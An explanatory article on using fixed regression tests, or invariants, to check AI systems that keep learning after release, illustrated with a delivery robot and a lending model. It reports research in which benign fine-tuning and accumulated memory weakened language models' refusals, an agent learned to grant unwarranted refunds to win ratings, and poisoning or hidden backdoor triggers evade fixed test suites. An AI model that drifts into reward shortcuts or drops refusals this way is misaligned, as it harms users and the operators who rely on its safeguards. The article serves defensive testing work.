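# Fixed regression tests for AI systems that keep learning after deployment

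## Why systems that keep learning are hard to test

Fixed regression tests check a few behaviours that should stay the same however much an AI system learns. Developers choose the tests once and rerun them every time the system changes. The tests matter most for *adaptive systems* (testers also call them self-learning), whose behaviour can change after release because they keep learning from the data they receive. A test result from last month may be a poor guide to how such a system behaves today.

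A delivery robot on a hilly campus might learn from every trip which paths are quick, how its wheels grip on wet leaves, and how fast it can take a corner with a full load. Its operators want all of this to change, since that is why they bought a robot that learns. They also want it to keep stopping when the ground ahead is too steep for it, whatever it learns about wet leaves.

A lender might use software that scores loan applications and adjusts its scoring as borrowers repay or default. After a year, the software may favour applicants it used to turn down, and the lender may welcome the change. But an applicant with no income, no savings and nothing to sell has no means to repay. Both the lender and the applicant need the software to keep refusing that loan, because it would leave the applicant with a hopeless debt.

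### Regression testing in ordinary software

Software developers have long used *regression testing* to check that parts of a program still work after it changes. A tester stores an input with its *expected result*, the output the program should give. After each change, a script runs the program on the stored inputs and compares the new outputs with the expected results. A mismatch means either that the change broke something that used to work, or that somebody changed the result on purpose and forgot to update the test.

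*Quality and Testing of Artificial Intelligence* (Mol and Collewijn, 2021), a white paper from the Dutch testing community TestNet, gives an example that suits fixed regression tests well. A program predicts the price of a house in euros as 700 times the living space, plus 500 times the plot area, plus 8,000 times the number of bedrooms, plus a score for the postcode. For a house with a living space of 110, a plot of 173 and four bedrooms, it must predict 195,500 before the postcode score. If a programmer tidies the code and types 800 instead of 8,000, the program predicts 166,700 for the same house, and the test fails on the next run.

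The test works because people who know the housing market wrote the rule, so anyone can calculate the right answer by hand. It also helps that a mistake in one term, such as bedrooms, leaves the plot term unchanged. A machine-learning model of house prices has weights too, but a training procedure finds them from past sales, and retraining can change all of them at once. Mol and Collewijn warn that a retrained model may behave entirely differently after even a limited change, and that its overall performance can improve while it gets worse for one group of cases.

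Ordinary programs also run in a few known settings. *Testing Autonomous Systems* (Linz, 2020) contrasts this with robots, which can pass their tests in one or a few environments and still be an extreme safety risk in real operation. This problem exists even for a robot that has stopped learning.

### Locked and adaptive systems

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which sets certification exams for professional testers, released version 2.0 of its AI testing syllabus in April 2026. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) divides AI systems by whether they keep changing after release. A *locked system* keeps the parameters it had at release until its developer retrains it. Self-driving cars often rely on locked systems for tasks such as lane detection. An *adaptive system*, such as one that learns by trial and error from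 a reward, can change its behaviour during use, in ways nobody can predict in detail. The syllabus gives the example of an online shop's recommendations, which follow customers' changing tastes.

Locked systems are far easier to test because the expected results don't change. When the developer replaces the model, testers normally treat it as a new system and start a new round of tests. Rounding and differences between processors can make even a locked neural network give slightly different outputs for the same input, but its underlying behaviour stays the same.

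Many chatbots fall between fixed and adaptive systems. The model stays the same while people talk to it, but the company replaces it from time to time. A lender could work the same way, with a new scoring model each quarter. If it instead adjusted the model's weights overnight based on every repayment, the system would be adaptive. A chatbot with frozen weights may keep notes from past conversations and use them in later ones, so its behaviour also changes with use. It makes sense to count any change to what a system has learned as an *update*, whether in its weights, stored memory or learned rules.

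### What learning breaks

One assumption behind regression testing, seldom stated, is that only developers change the system. When a programmer alters a program, there is a record of who made the change and when, usually with a list of edited lines, and testers then run the tests. An adaptive lending system changes because some borrowers repaid their loans. Nobody wrote the change and perhaps nobody noticed it, so nothing prompts testers to rerun the tests. Marselis, in another chapter of the 2020 book, describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that gets better at avoiding obstacles as it records the layout of the rooms, without a developer making any change. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues suggest that, before release, testers can simulate changes in the environment or test the learning mechanism itself. But they concede that testers cannot prepare test cases for new behaviour that nobody can foresee.

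Stored answers also go out of date. Suppose that in January the lending system refuses a ski instructor who earns well in winter and nothing in summer, and testers store "refuse" as the expected result. By autumn several hundred seasonal workers have repaid their loans, and the system approves the same application, so the regression test fails. The failure alone doesn't show whether the system has gone wrong or has learned what the lender hoped it would learn. Marselis makes the general point that today's correct outcome may differ from tomorrow's, which may also be correct.

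Testing can itself change a system that keeps learning. A tester can run a case on ordinary software a thousand times and expect the program to stay the same, but an adaptive system, as Dussa-Zieger and colleagues note, may change during the testing or because of it. Suppose testers send a lending system two hundred invented applications from people who look like good borrowers. The system approves them, receives no repayments because the borrowers don't exist, and starts to give lower scores to real people with similar applications. A robot rewarded for completed deliveries could learn something worse. If it rightly stops at a slope in fifty test runs, it makes no deliveries in those runs and may learn that stopping earns no reward. Testers can protect the live system by testing a saved copy of its learned state, called a *snapshot*.

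### The oracle problem

The ski instructor's case is an example of what testers call the *oracle problem*, the lack of a rule or person (an *oracle*) to decide whether an output is correct. The formula is the oracle for the hand-written house-price program. Mol and Collewijn observe that the learned model has no oracle, because nobody can fully establish the correct price of a house.

Expected results are hard to determine for locked systems too. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues attribute this difficulty to outputs that vary for the same input, incomplete specifications, tasks too complex for a person to check, and users who disagree about what a good answer looks like. Learning after release adds to the difficulty because even a sound set of expected results may quickly become invalid.

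One response is to compare versions of a system instead of checking its outputs against right answers. *Statement 30*, part of the Australian Government's guidance to agencies on AI, calls traditional regression testing "insufficient" and suggests, among other things, *back-to-back testing*, which runs two versions on the same historical data. This detects changes well, but it doesn't show whether they are improvements, and it misses errors that both versions make, such as approving the same bad loan.

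Testers can also judge a system by its average performance. Mol and Collewijn note that a model may well pass a test with 80% accuracy, and that a single wrong prediction is not a bug. That seems right for predicting house prices, but when a robot is at the top of a steep ramp, the tester is looking for a single wrong output.

### The answers that may not move

The expected answer for the ski instructor changed because new evidence came in about how seasonal workers repay. The answer for the applicant with no means to repay doesn't depend on such evidence, because the lender set it by policy before the system had seen any data. Similarly, the slope angle at which the robot tips over depends on its shape and load, and successful deliveries won't change it.

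Fixed regression tests are based on the idea that testers should let most of an adaptive system's expected results change but keep a small set fixed. The oracle problem largely disappears for that set, because people have already decided the answers on grounds that the system's learning doesn't affect. Such a requirement is an *invariant*, meaning it must hold after every update. The check can be very simple, such as whether the wheels stopped or whether the application was refused. The tester doesn't need to know the best route down the hill or what interest rate suits a ski instructor. One of the remedies that Dussa-Zieger and colleagues list for the oracle problem is similar: testers agree on limits for the output, such as a maximum distance within which a self-driving car must stop.

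Somebody still has to decide how many degrees count as steep, or whether an applicant with no income but a wealthy guarantor has the means to repay. People can debate such questions in advance and write the answers down, which is much easier than judging every morning whether last night's changed credit decisions were improvements. The resulting tests are only a partial check, since a robot could stop at every steep slope and still be very bad at delivering parcels. CMU's *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of course slides, likewise presents invariants as a way to check "partial model properties".

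Steep slopes and loan applicants who cannot possibly repay are rare, which is a reason to test them separately. If one application in ten thousand comes from such a person, a system that approves every one of these applicants loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, which is too little to notice in an overall score.

Rare or extreme inputs are called *corner cases*, and they often combine several conditions near their limits, as when the robot is on a steep slope in the rain with a full load and an almost flat battery. Mol and Collewijn describe a corner test that takes the extreme values of all the input variables, either those found in the test data or those the model could possibly receive. Heller and Gurung, in *Highly Automated Corner Cases Extraction*, instead use the term for "inputs yielding an unexpectedly bad AI performance". By their definition, an input stops being a corner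 case once the system handles it well, so the collection changes with every update. This definition is useful for finding weak spots, but for a suite that should stay the same between updates, testers should define corner cases by the inputs themselves.

Some corner cases don't belong in a fixed regression suite. For example, a loan applicant with an enormous income and equally enormous debts is an extreme input, but the right decision may well change as the lender learns more.

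### How testers arrived at the idea

Testers seem to have developed this idea one part at a time. Feldt (2016), in Swedish slides on testing AI, proposed testing overall properties and whether goals are met instead of specific outputs, and drawing test data from a "library" of difficult situations. *Testing in the digital age* (van de Ven, Marselis and Shaukat, 2018) added intelligent behaviour, morality and personality to the quality characteristics in the existing standards. In 2020, Marselis wrote that a learning system's output must always fall within some boundaries, even when the correct output changes over time.

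Numan, a test consultant who also contributed to the 2020 book, came closest. He uses the term "contracts" for results that a system must never produce, such as offensive language or driving into a pedestrian, and he wants them in a test set that runs again with every new version. He writes that a broken contract should count as a blocking issue "or at least be given a high weight". The second option is much weaker, because enough good results elsewhere can offset a broken contract in the total score. A lending system could approve the hopeless loan and still beat last month's score. Numan also advises testers to look for side effects of contracts, which is sound because a robot could obey the rule about steep inclines by stopping on every incline, however gentle.

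Mol and Collewijn advise that, with each update, testers keep the original test data and its results and run a second set with current data alongside it. They see the old set mainly as a record of how the model has developed, and don't go as far as requiring certain answers to stay the same.

By April 2026 the ISTQB syllabus included a version of the idea. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues suggest that testers run an automated suite, focused on core functionality, whenever the system has changed significantly, to verify that its adaptations are safe. They add that testers can check whether performance has fallen past a threshold, either after such a change or during ongoing monitoring.

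The advice is good, but two of its terms are imprecise. "Core functionality" isn't quite the same as behaviour that must not change. The robot's core function is to deliver parcels, and how it delivers them should improve, but stopping at a steep slope is a limit on that function that must not change. And a tester who waits for "significant changes" has to know which changes are significant before running the tests. A lending system that shifts a little after each repayment may never make a change anyone would call significant, while its score for the applicant with no means to repay rises towards approval a fraction of a point at a time.

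## How learning after deployment damages behaviour that was right

A lending system can start approving an applicant with no means to repay even though nobody has attacked it and its code has no fault. Learning improves a system's results on the data it receives, and those data rarely include cases such as a steep slope or a loan the applicant can't repay. New data may also overwrite an old skill, the system may never get feedback on the decisions that matter, or rewards can favour a shortcut. Users sometimes feed a system bad input on purpose.

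### New data overwrite old skills

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of an earlier skill when a system trains on new data. It happens because a model uses the same weights for many skills. A training step changes whichever weights affected the output on the latest example, even if earlier skills depend on them.

Suppose the delivery robot adds up a few warning signs and stops when the total exceeds 4. Ground that tilts downwards counts for 2, losing sight of the paving ahead counts for 3, and slipping wheels count for 2. At the top of a steep ramp the ground tilts and the paving drops out of view, so the total is 5 and the robot stops. In October, wet leaves cover the flat paths. The wheels slip and the camera can't see the paving, which also makes 5, so the robot keeps stopping unnecessarily. Training fixes this by cutting the weights for slipping wheels and hidden paving by 1.5 each.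 The total for wet leaves falls to 2, and the robot drives on, as it should. But the total for the steep ramp falls to 3.5, so the robot drives down the ramp as well. October's data contained no ramps, so the training did nothing to keep that total above 4.

Real neural networks have far more weights, and the overlap between skills is harder to see. Researchers have measured the effect closely in language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and then often *fine-tune* them (train them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job). Refusal resembles an invariant, since learning to summarise news is no reason for a model to start helping with fraud.

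Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that harmless training data can do this damage. They trained two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one pass each through Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model the same 330 harmful requests before and after training, and GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The damage was uneven, with safety consistently weaker on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than in the other categories.

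Later work repeated the finding with narrower training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports weaker refusals after training on school maths, sentiment labels or code, and treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial damage from school maths, though less than from openly harmful examples.

An adaptive system learns one thing after another. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested something closer to this in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and gave the model the same 240 harmful requests after each stage. Averaged over the six orders, Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% of the requests at the start and 33.5% at the end. Gemma-2-9B went from 2.1% to 8.5%. Mistral-7B went from 52.1%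 to 68.7%, so it had much less safe behaviour to lose. These are small models, none newer than 2024, and the exact figures may not carry over to today's largest systems.

The order of the tasks mattered a great deal. Llama's compliance rose to only 10.4% when science questions came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. A developer who checks a batch of data once and finds it harmless therefore can't assume that it will stay harmless for later versions of the model. The damage can also shrink as training continues. In one order, Mistral's compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% after the final task, so a tester who looked only at the end would have missed the worst point.

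Meanwhile the models got better at their tasks. Llama's score for code rose from 7.3 to about 53 on a 100-point scale of similarity to the correct text. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also reports that within a single task, accuracy kept rising with more passes through the data while safety got worse, although the effect was milder for maths and code than for harmful data. Qi and colleagues had found that extra passes didn't necessarily add to the damage, so the amount of training is a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost.

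Researchers still disagree about why refusals are so fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work. Safety training may affect little more than the first few words of a reply, or it may depend on a small share of the weights. The weights may also start in a safe region and move out of it when the model is trained on a new task. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the fragility to a mechanism near the output that steers the model towards refusing.

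*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning of models that take spoken input suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm intact. If that holds more widely, a system can still recognise a dangerous input after it has stopped acting on that recognition. A tester who checks only whether the robot's camera software still labels the ramp "steep" could get the right label every time while the robot drives down the ramp, so the test has to check how the robot moves.

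### Feedback that never arrives

A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new decision system come from decisions people made under the old one.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes loan data from the Australian bank CommBank. The researchers could see whether an applicant defaulted within five months only if the bank had funded the loan. People from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those with funded loans, so the default data underrepresented them.

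Missing feedback often keeps a system too strict. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) gives the example of people with no credit history. The model predicts that they won't repay and refuses them credit, so they never build a history that could correct the prediction. Missing feedback can also make a system too lenient, because later learning can undo a correct refusal when no evidence confirms it.

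A lending system might approve an applicant when b + w·z > 0, where b is a base score of 1, w is a weight of −6, and z is 1 for someone with no income and 0 for everyone else. The system approves an applicant with an income, who scores 1, and refuses an applicant with no income, who scores 1 − 6 = −5.

The system keeps learning from the repayment records of the people it approved, who all have z = 0, so w has no effect on their scores. Ordinary training corrects w in proportion to z, so these records leave w unchanged, however many there are.

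Something else does change w. Many training methods use *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update so that the model doesn't lean too heavily on patterns that may be accidental. Suppose weight decay multiplies w by 0.999 each time, and hold b fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. After n updates, the score for an applicant with no income is

1 − 6 × 0.999ⁿ

This score becomes positive once 0.999ⁿ falls below 1/6. Taking logarithms gives n > ln 6 ÷ (−ln 0.999) ≈ 1,790.9, so the first approval comes at update 1,791.

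| Updates | w | Score with no income | Decision | Score with an income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.000 | −5.000 | refuse | 1 |
| 500 | −3.638 | −2.638 | refuse | 1 |
| 1,000 | −2.206 | −1.206 | refuse | 1 |
| 1,500 | −1.338 | −0.338 | refuse | 1 |
| 1,790 | −1.0009 | −0.0009 | refuse | 1 |
| 1,791 | −0.9999 | +0.0001 | approve | 1 |

The change takes almost five years if the system updates once a night, but only 18 days if it updates after every repayment and receives a hundred repayments a day.

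The last column of the table shows why the lender's usual reports would miss this. Every applicant with an income scores 1 throughout and gets the same decision as on the first day, so the shrinking of w cannot change the system's accuracy on these applicants. They are also the only people whose repayments the lender sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have found the same weakness in practice, with tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresenting a lending algorithm's accuracy across all applicants.

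A single stored test case with z = 1 is enough to detect the change. It passes 1,790 times and fails at the next update. But its score starts changing at the first update, so the lender could be warned much sooner by an alarm on the *margin*, which is how far the output is from becoming a violation.

After update 1,791, the system starts to receive the missing evidence, because people with no income get loans and default on them. Those records have z = 1 and push w back down. But a lender that needs five months to see a default, as in the CommBank data, would keep lending to people with no income for months before the first correction.

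Real scoring models have many more inputs, and a lender could keep w from changing by training on data that still includes old records of defaults by people with no income. It could also estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid and train on the estimates. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that such estimates have only modest potential to improve credit scoring, and saw more promise in better ways of evaluating the models. The lender doesn't need an estimate for an applicant with no means to repay, because its policy already determines the decision.

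The robot has the same problem. As long as it stops at every steep slope, it never tips over on one, so it collects no evidence that steep slopes are dangerous. In general, a system gets less evidence that an invariant is needed the more reliably it obeys it.

### Rewards that favour a shortcut

Some systems learn from a reward, such as a point for each completed delivery or a customer's rating. Learning makes them more likely to repeat whatever they did before a high reward, whether or not that action caused the reward. If the robot once takes a slope slightly steeper than its limit on a dry day, it arrives early and earns its point. The reward doesn't reflect how close the robot came to tipping over, so the next update makes it more likely to take the steep route again.

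In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a customer-service agent that learned a shortcut of this kind. An *agent* is a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, and this one was built on a language model. It stored its past conversations along with the customers' ratings and consulted them when a new customer wrote in. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of conversation and gave the agent ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

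Ten queries are a small sample, so the exact round deserves little weight. The suddenness of the change matters more, because the lender's score moved gradually towards approval over 1,790 updates, while a single well-rated refund was enough to change the service agent. Its operators would have seen no sign of the coming change in the test results at round 50.

In a larger experiment, the same researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a set of memories of past experiences and a new query. In one case, a medical agent whose earlier patients had rated reassurance highly told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven leading models, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases. The researchers wrote the memories to provoke such failures, so this figure is not an estimate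 of how often they happen in ordinary use. None of the models gave an unsafe answer without the memories, which is strong evidence that the memories were the cause.

### Agents that learn through stored memory

The service agent learned only from its stored conversations, and its weights never changed. Memory can weaken safe behaviour even when customers don't give ratings.

Shao and colleagues let a coding agent, built on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through three rounds of real software problems and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful output rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests. A test that counts only successful harm would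 therefore show less than half the loss that a test of refusals would.

They also found damage when neither the weights nor the memory changed. Over 20 rounds, an optimising program rearranged the steps of another coding agent to raise its score on programming problems, and the share of malicious requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning arrangement produced three answers and chose among them, which looked harmless, but the choosing step tended to pick the more detailed answer, and for a malicious request that was often the more harmful one.

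In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experience alone can make agents more likely to follow harmful instructions. They gave agents based on seven language models a memory of ordinary web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful instructions. Compliance rose in all 21 comparisons across three sets of tests. In a simulated household, GPT-4o carried out 21.2% of the harmful instructions without memories and 29.0% with them, while DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 24.5% to 36.4%. When the agents kept adding to their memory and the researchers tested them every 20 steps, most of the rise came early, and no model returned to its starting level.

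A longer prompt can disturb a language model whatever it contains, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the memories with padding of the same length. DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 32.3% of the harmful household instructions with memories it had gathered on the job, but the rate stayed at 24.5% with padding. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the damage. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what is recorded when a task succeeds. A memory of lighting a stove describes how to light it but not when to leave it unlit. Likewise, a robot that remembers only its completed deliveries has no record of the ramp where it rightly stopped.

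Some of the earlier behaviour was also safe only because the agent couldn't complete the task. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that turned from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, memory mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. A test case that passes because the system is incapable may fail as soon as the system becomes more competent, even if learning hasn't made it less cautious.

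Selecting memories by task success can make the damage worse. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that memory systems which do this can keep harmful entries and discard those that matter for safety. Once an agent has lost its memory of a constraint, later versions have no record of it unless somebody puts it back.

A monthly count of violations doesn't show on its own whether memory caused them. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, covering 20 months as it approached collapse. Violations increased as the agent's memory grew, but they also increased for an agent with no memory. The emails had become more numerous and more sensitive. Testers call such a change in the inputs *drift*, and it can make a system look worse even when its learned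 behaviour hasn't changed.

To separate the two effects, the researchers saved a snapshot of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 test requests on each one, without letting the tests add to the memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent without memory answered the same request safely and the unsafe content could have come from the stored material. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, the rate of violations due to memory rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that searched widely through old material. The rate stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%, for a design that favoured recent exchanges. Some of the requests had already caused problems in a pilot run, so ordinary users would see fewer violations. The upward trend is still informative because only the memory changed between snapshots.

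### Poisoned input from users

*Poisoning* means feeding a learning system data that will make it behave badly. In the lender's case, a ring of fraudsters could declare tiny incomes, take out small loans and repay them promptly until the system learned that income hardly matters. Then they could apply for large loans. Each repayment would be genuine, so a check for false records would find nothing wrong.

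The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

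Tay is weaker evidence of poisoned learning than its fame suggests. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had written, and that some of its hateful posts were produced this way, which requires no learning. Microsoft's testers could have found this fault before release by asking Tay to repeat something vile, but they could not have tested for what it would learn from its users the next day.

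*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that an attacker could also target an agent's memory by adding many entries that resemble a safety rule, so that the software merges the real rule with them or deletes it. Such attacks have received little study so far, but ordinary use already dilutes safety rules as other memories accumulate.

### What an unchanged test case can expose

An unchanged test case works best when the problem is missing feedback. Running the stored applicant with no income just once after each update provides the one piece of evidence that the lender's own records can't contain.

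Such a case can also detect forgetting, but only if the damage affects the stored input. Qi and colleagues found that some kinds of harmful request got through far more often than others, and the robot might still stop on a dry ramp but no longer on a wet one. For an agent with memory, testers must also load the memory before they run the case, because without it the service and medical agents would have passed every time.

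Fixed tests catch a reward shortcut if it leads to an output that somebody has already forbidden. The steep-slope case fails when the robot drives down the slope, regardless of the delivery points it was trying to earn. The refund habit is harder to catch, because a suite about malicious code or abusive language would not cover it. Somebody would have had to think of refunds beforehand and store a case in which the customer has no right to one.

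Poisoning that shifts behaviour broadly, as the fraudsters' repayments would, can make an unchanged test case fail, just as forgetting can. But Qi and colleagues also showed that an attacker can train a model to refuse ordinary test requests and comply only when a request contains a hidden trigger. A fixed suite without the trigger will not detect this behaviour, however often it runs.

Even a failed test case doesn't identify the cause. The robot's failure on the ramp looks the same whether the cause was training on wet leaves, a badly chosen reward or a prankster's input. To tell these apart, testers have to change one thing at a time, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did when they ran the same request with and without the agent's memory.

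## Choosing the behaviour that must not change

Before testers can store a case about refunds, slopes or loans, somebody has to decide exactly which outputs would be wrong. Obvious rules can fail in some situations: "stop on steep slopes" fails when the slope is too steep for the robot to stop, and "refuse people with no income" excludes some people who could easily repay a loan. Defining wrong outputs formally makes such faults easier to find before they end up in a test suite.

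### What an invariant requires

An invariant has the form

fₜ(x) ∈ A(x) for every update t and every input x in R

The number t counts updates, starting from 0 at release, and fₜ is the system after update t. In the lending system whose weight slowly shrank, f₁₇₉₀ refuses the applicant with no income and f₁₇₉₁ approves the loan. The symbol fₜ covers the whole system, including any stored memory, and not only the central model. For the robot, it includes the brakes and motors as well as the software that labels a ramp "steep".

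An input x is one occasion on which the system has to act. For the lender, it is a complete application. For the robot, it is a combination of the angle and grip of the ground ahead, the load on board and the speed. The *invariant region* R is the set of inputs to which the requirement applies, such as every approach to a slope above some angle.

A(x) is the set of outputs that the invariant allows for x, and ∈ means "belongs to". At a steep slope, A(x) might contain waiting, turning back and taking another path. For the applicant with no means to repay, it might contain a refusal and a referral to a member of staff. The set can differ between inputs. Gentle braking may be enough for a robot moving at 1 metre per second but too little for one moving at 2, which has to brake sooner.

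The output can change between updates as long as it stays in A(x). The robot might wait at the top of a ramp in March and take a newly learned detour in June, and both are allowed. An ordinary regression test with one expected result is the special case where A(x) contains a single output. Outside R, the invariant doesn't limit what the system learns.

One forbidden output from any updated version breaks the invariant. If the system can give different outputs for the same input x, as language models often do, every possible output must be in A(x). Testers can't try every input in R, so they test a sample.

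Machine-learning testers use a similar word, *invariance*, in a different sense. An invariance test changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name, and checks that the decision stays the same, so that fₜ(x) = fₜ(x′), where x′ is the altered application. The test compares two inputs on one version of the system. A system that approved every loan, including those that applicants had no hope of repaying, would pass it.

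### Why an average isn't enough

A lender will usually also have an accuracy target, for example that each version must get at least 90% of a set of past applications right. The lender can reasonably change this target, for example lowering it to 87% in a recession, when repayment is harder to predict. The target also doesn't specify which decisions may be wrong.

*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a fault in how the whole field tests models. Researchers usually hold back part of their data from training and report the share of it that the model gets right. Every example counts equally, so the score depends mostly on common inputs. If people appear in only a few of the test pictures, mistakes about people hardly affect it. Every mistake also counts equally, although mistaking a person for an animal is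 worse than mistaking a cat for a dog. The score also ignores the circumstances, such as whether a cyclist was near the stop sign that the model missed. A model with 99% accuracy can therefore make severe mistakes in the remaining 1% of cases.

Many researchers now also test models on data with a different mix of inputs, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that the result is still an average over a dataset. They trace the habit of averaging to the success of statistical methods in language processing in the 1990s. In 1986, two researchers had proposed testing a language system on both a random sample and a separate set of sentences that expressed the same meaning in different ways.

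Rostamzadeh and colleagues go further and claim that testing on averages "actively discourages" developers from looking for corner cases. They give examples but don't measure what developers do, so the claim is plausible but unproven. Their narrower point, that an average can hide a rare disaster, follows from arithmetic.

They recommend that developers write tests for corner cases and rank failures by severity. A self-driving car that misidentifies a drink can has made a smaller mistake than one that misidentifies a pedestrian. A lender could try to include severity in its average error by counting each loan to somebody with no means to repay as, say, 100 ordinary mistakes. If one application in ten thousand comes from such a person, approving all of these applications adds 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 to the average error per application. The same update offsets that increase if it cuts ordinary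 mistakes from 10% of applications to 9%. If it cuts them any further, the new version scores better than the old one despite approving every applicant who has no means to repay.

A much larger weight would rule out that exchange. But then a handful of rare applications would dominate the score, and the lender would learn little from it about ordinary loans. It is simpler to leave the average unchanged and check the rare cases separately, with no exchange allowed.

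An economist might object that a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, and that a rule with no exceptions treats one harm as infinitely bad. The objection is fair, and it suggests that invariants suit behaviour that requires little sacrifice. Refusing one application in ten thousand costs the lender almost nothing, and the robot can usually take a detour. But if the robot were carrying medicine and the only path to the clinic ran down the slope, the operators would have to weigh a late delivery against an accident, and an invariant would be a poor way to make that decision.

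### A procedure for choosing

The search for invariants should begin with harm. The robot's operators can list the ways it might hurt someone, such as tipping over onto a child or rolling into a road, and work back to the situations where they could happen. A lender can go through the laws it must obey and its own credit policy. Neither should begin with the system's current outputs, because turning those into invariants would also preserve accidental behaviour, such as the refusal of the ski instructor.

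For each candidate, somebody then writes down the region, the allowed outcomes, the reason and the owner. The owner is a person with the authority to decide whether the rule should still apply, such as the lender's head of credit policy.

Testers need to define the region using facts they can establish without relying on the system. "Slopes that the robot classifies as steep" would be a bad definition because learning changes how the robot classifies slopes. If the robot stopped classifying any slope as steep, the region would be empty and it would pass every test.

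The next step is to ask whether any honest new evidence could make a different output correct for the same input. Repayments that a ring of fraudsters makes to mislead the system are not honest evidence. News about one applicant doesn't count either, because it changes the input. If a woman with no means to repay finds a job, the lender has a new input outside the region, and its answer to the old one was still correct.

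The ski instructor's refusal fails this test because repayments by other seasonal workers could make approval the right decision. A requirement that the robot always use the path behind the library because it is quickest also fails. When a candidate fails, its owner can narrow the region, allow more outcomes or rely on the accuracy target to cover the behaviour.

A lender could cheat by calling "we don't lend to seasonal workers" a policy and saying that no evidence can bear on it. To prevent this, the recorded reason has to state what the policy is for, and the owner has to ask whether evidence could prove that reason wrong. If the lender refuses seasonal workers because it believes they don't repay, repayment data can prove it wrong. Repayment data couldn't disprove the reason for refusing somebody with no means to repay, which is that they would have no money to repay with.

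### A slope where the robot can't stop

Suppose the robot stands on a slope at an angle θ with its wheels locked. Gravity pulls it down the slope with a force of mg sin θ, where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction can hold it with a force of at most μmg cos θ. The *friction coefficient* μ is a number that is higher when the wheels grip the ground better. The robot slides when the pull exceeds the greatest possible friction:

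mg sin θ > μmg cos θ, which simplifies to tan θ > μ

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, sliding begins at about 26.6°. If wet leaves reduce the coefficient to 0.2, it begins at 11.3°. The mass cancels out, so in this simple model a heavier load doesn't change the angle.

On a steeper slope, the robot can apply its brakes when told to stop and still keep moving. A test that checked only whether it had applied the brakes would pass even if the robot slid into the road.

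Brakes also lose much of their effect well before the sliding limit. A robot moving downhill at speed v needs a distance of v² ÷ (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)) to stop, assuming that its brakes use all the available grip. At 1.5 metres per second, this gives:

| Slope | Stopping distance, μ = 0.5 | Stopping distance, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.23 m | 0.57 m |
| 8° | 0.32 m | 1.95 m |
| 10° | 0.36 m | 4.92 m |
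| 20° | 0.90 m | cannot stop |
| 25° | 3.76 m | cannot stop |
| 27° | cannot stop | cannot stop |

The robot therefore has to decide before it reaches the slope, so the rule changes from "stop on steep slopes" to "do not enter steep slopes". The region has to begin far enough back for the robot to brake on level ground. On wet leaves at 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 0.57 metres to stop, plus 0.75 metres if the brakes take half a second to act.

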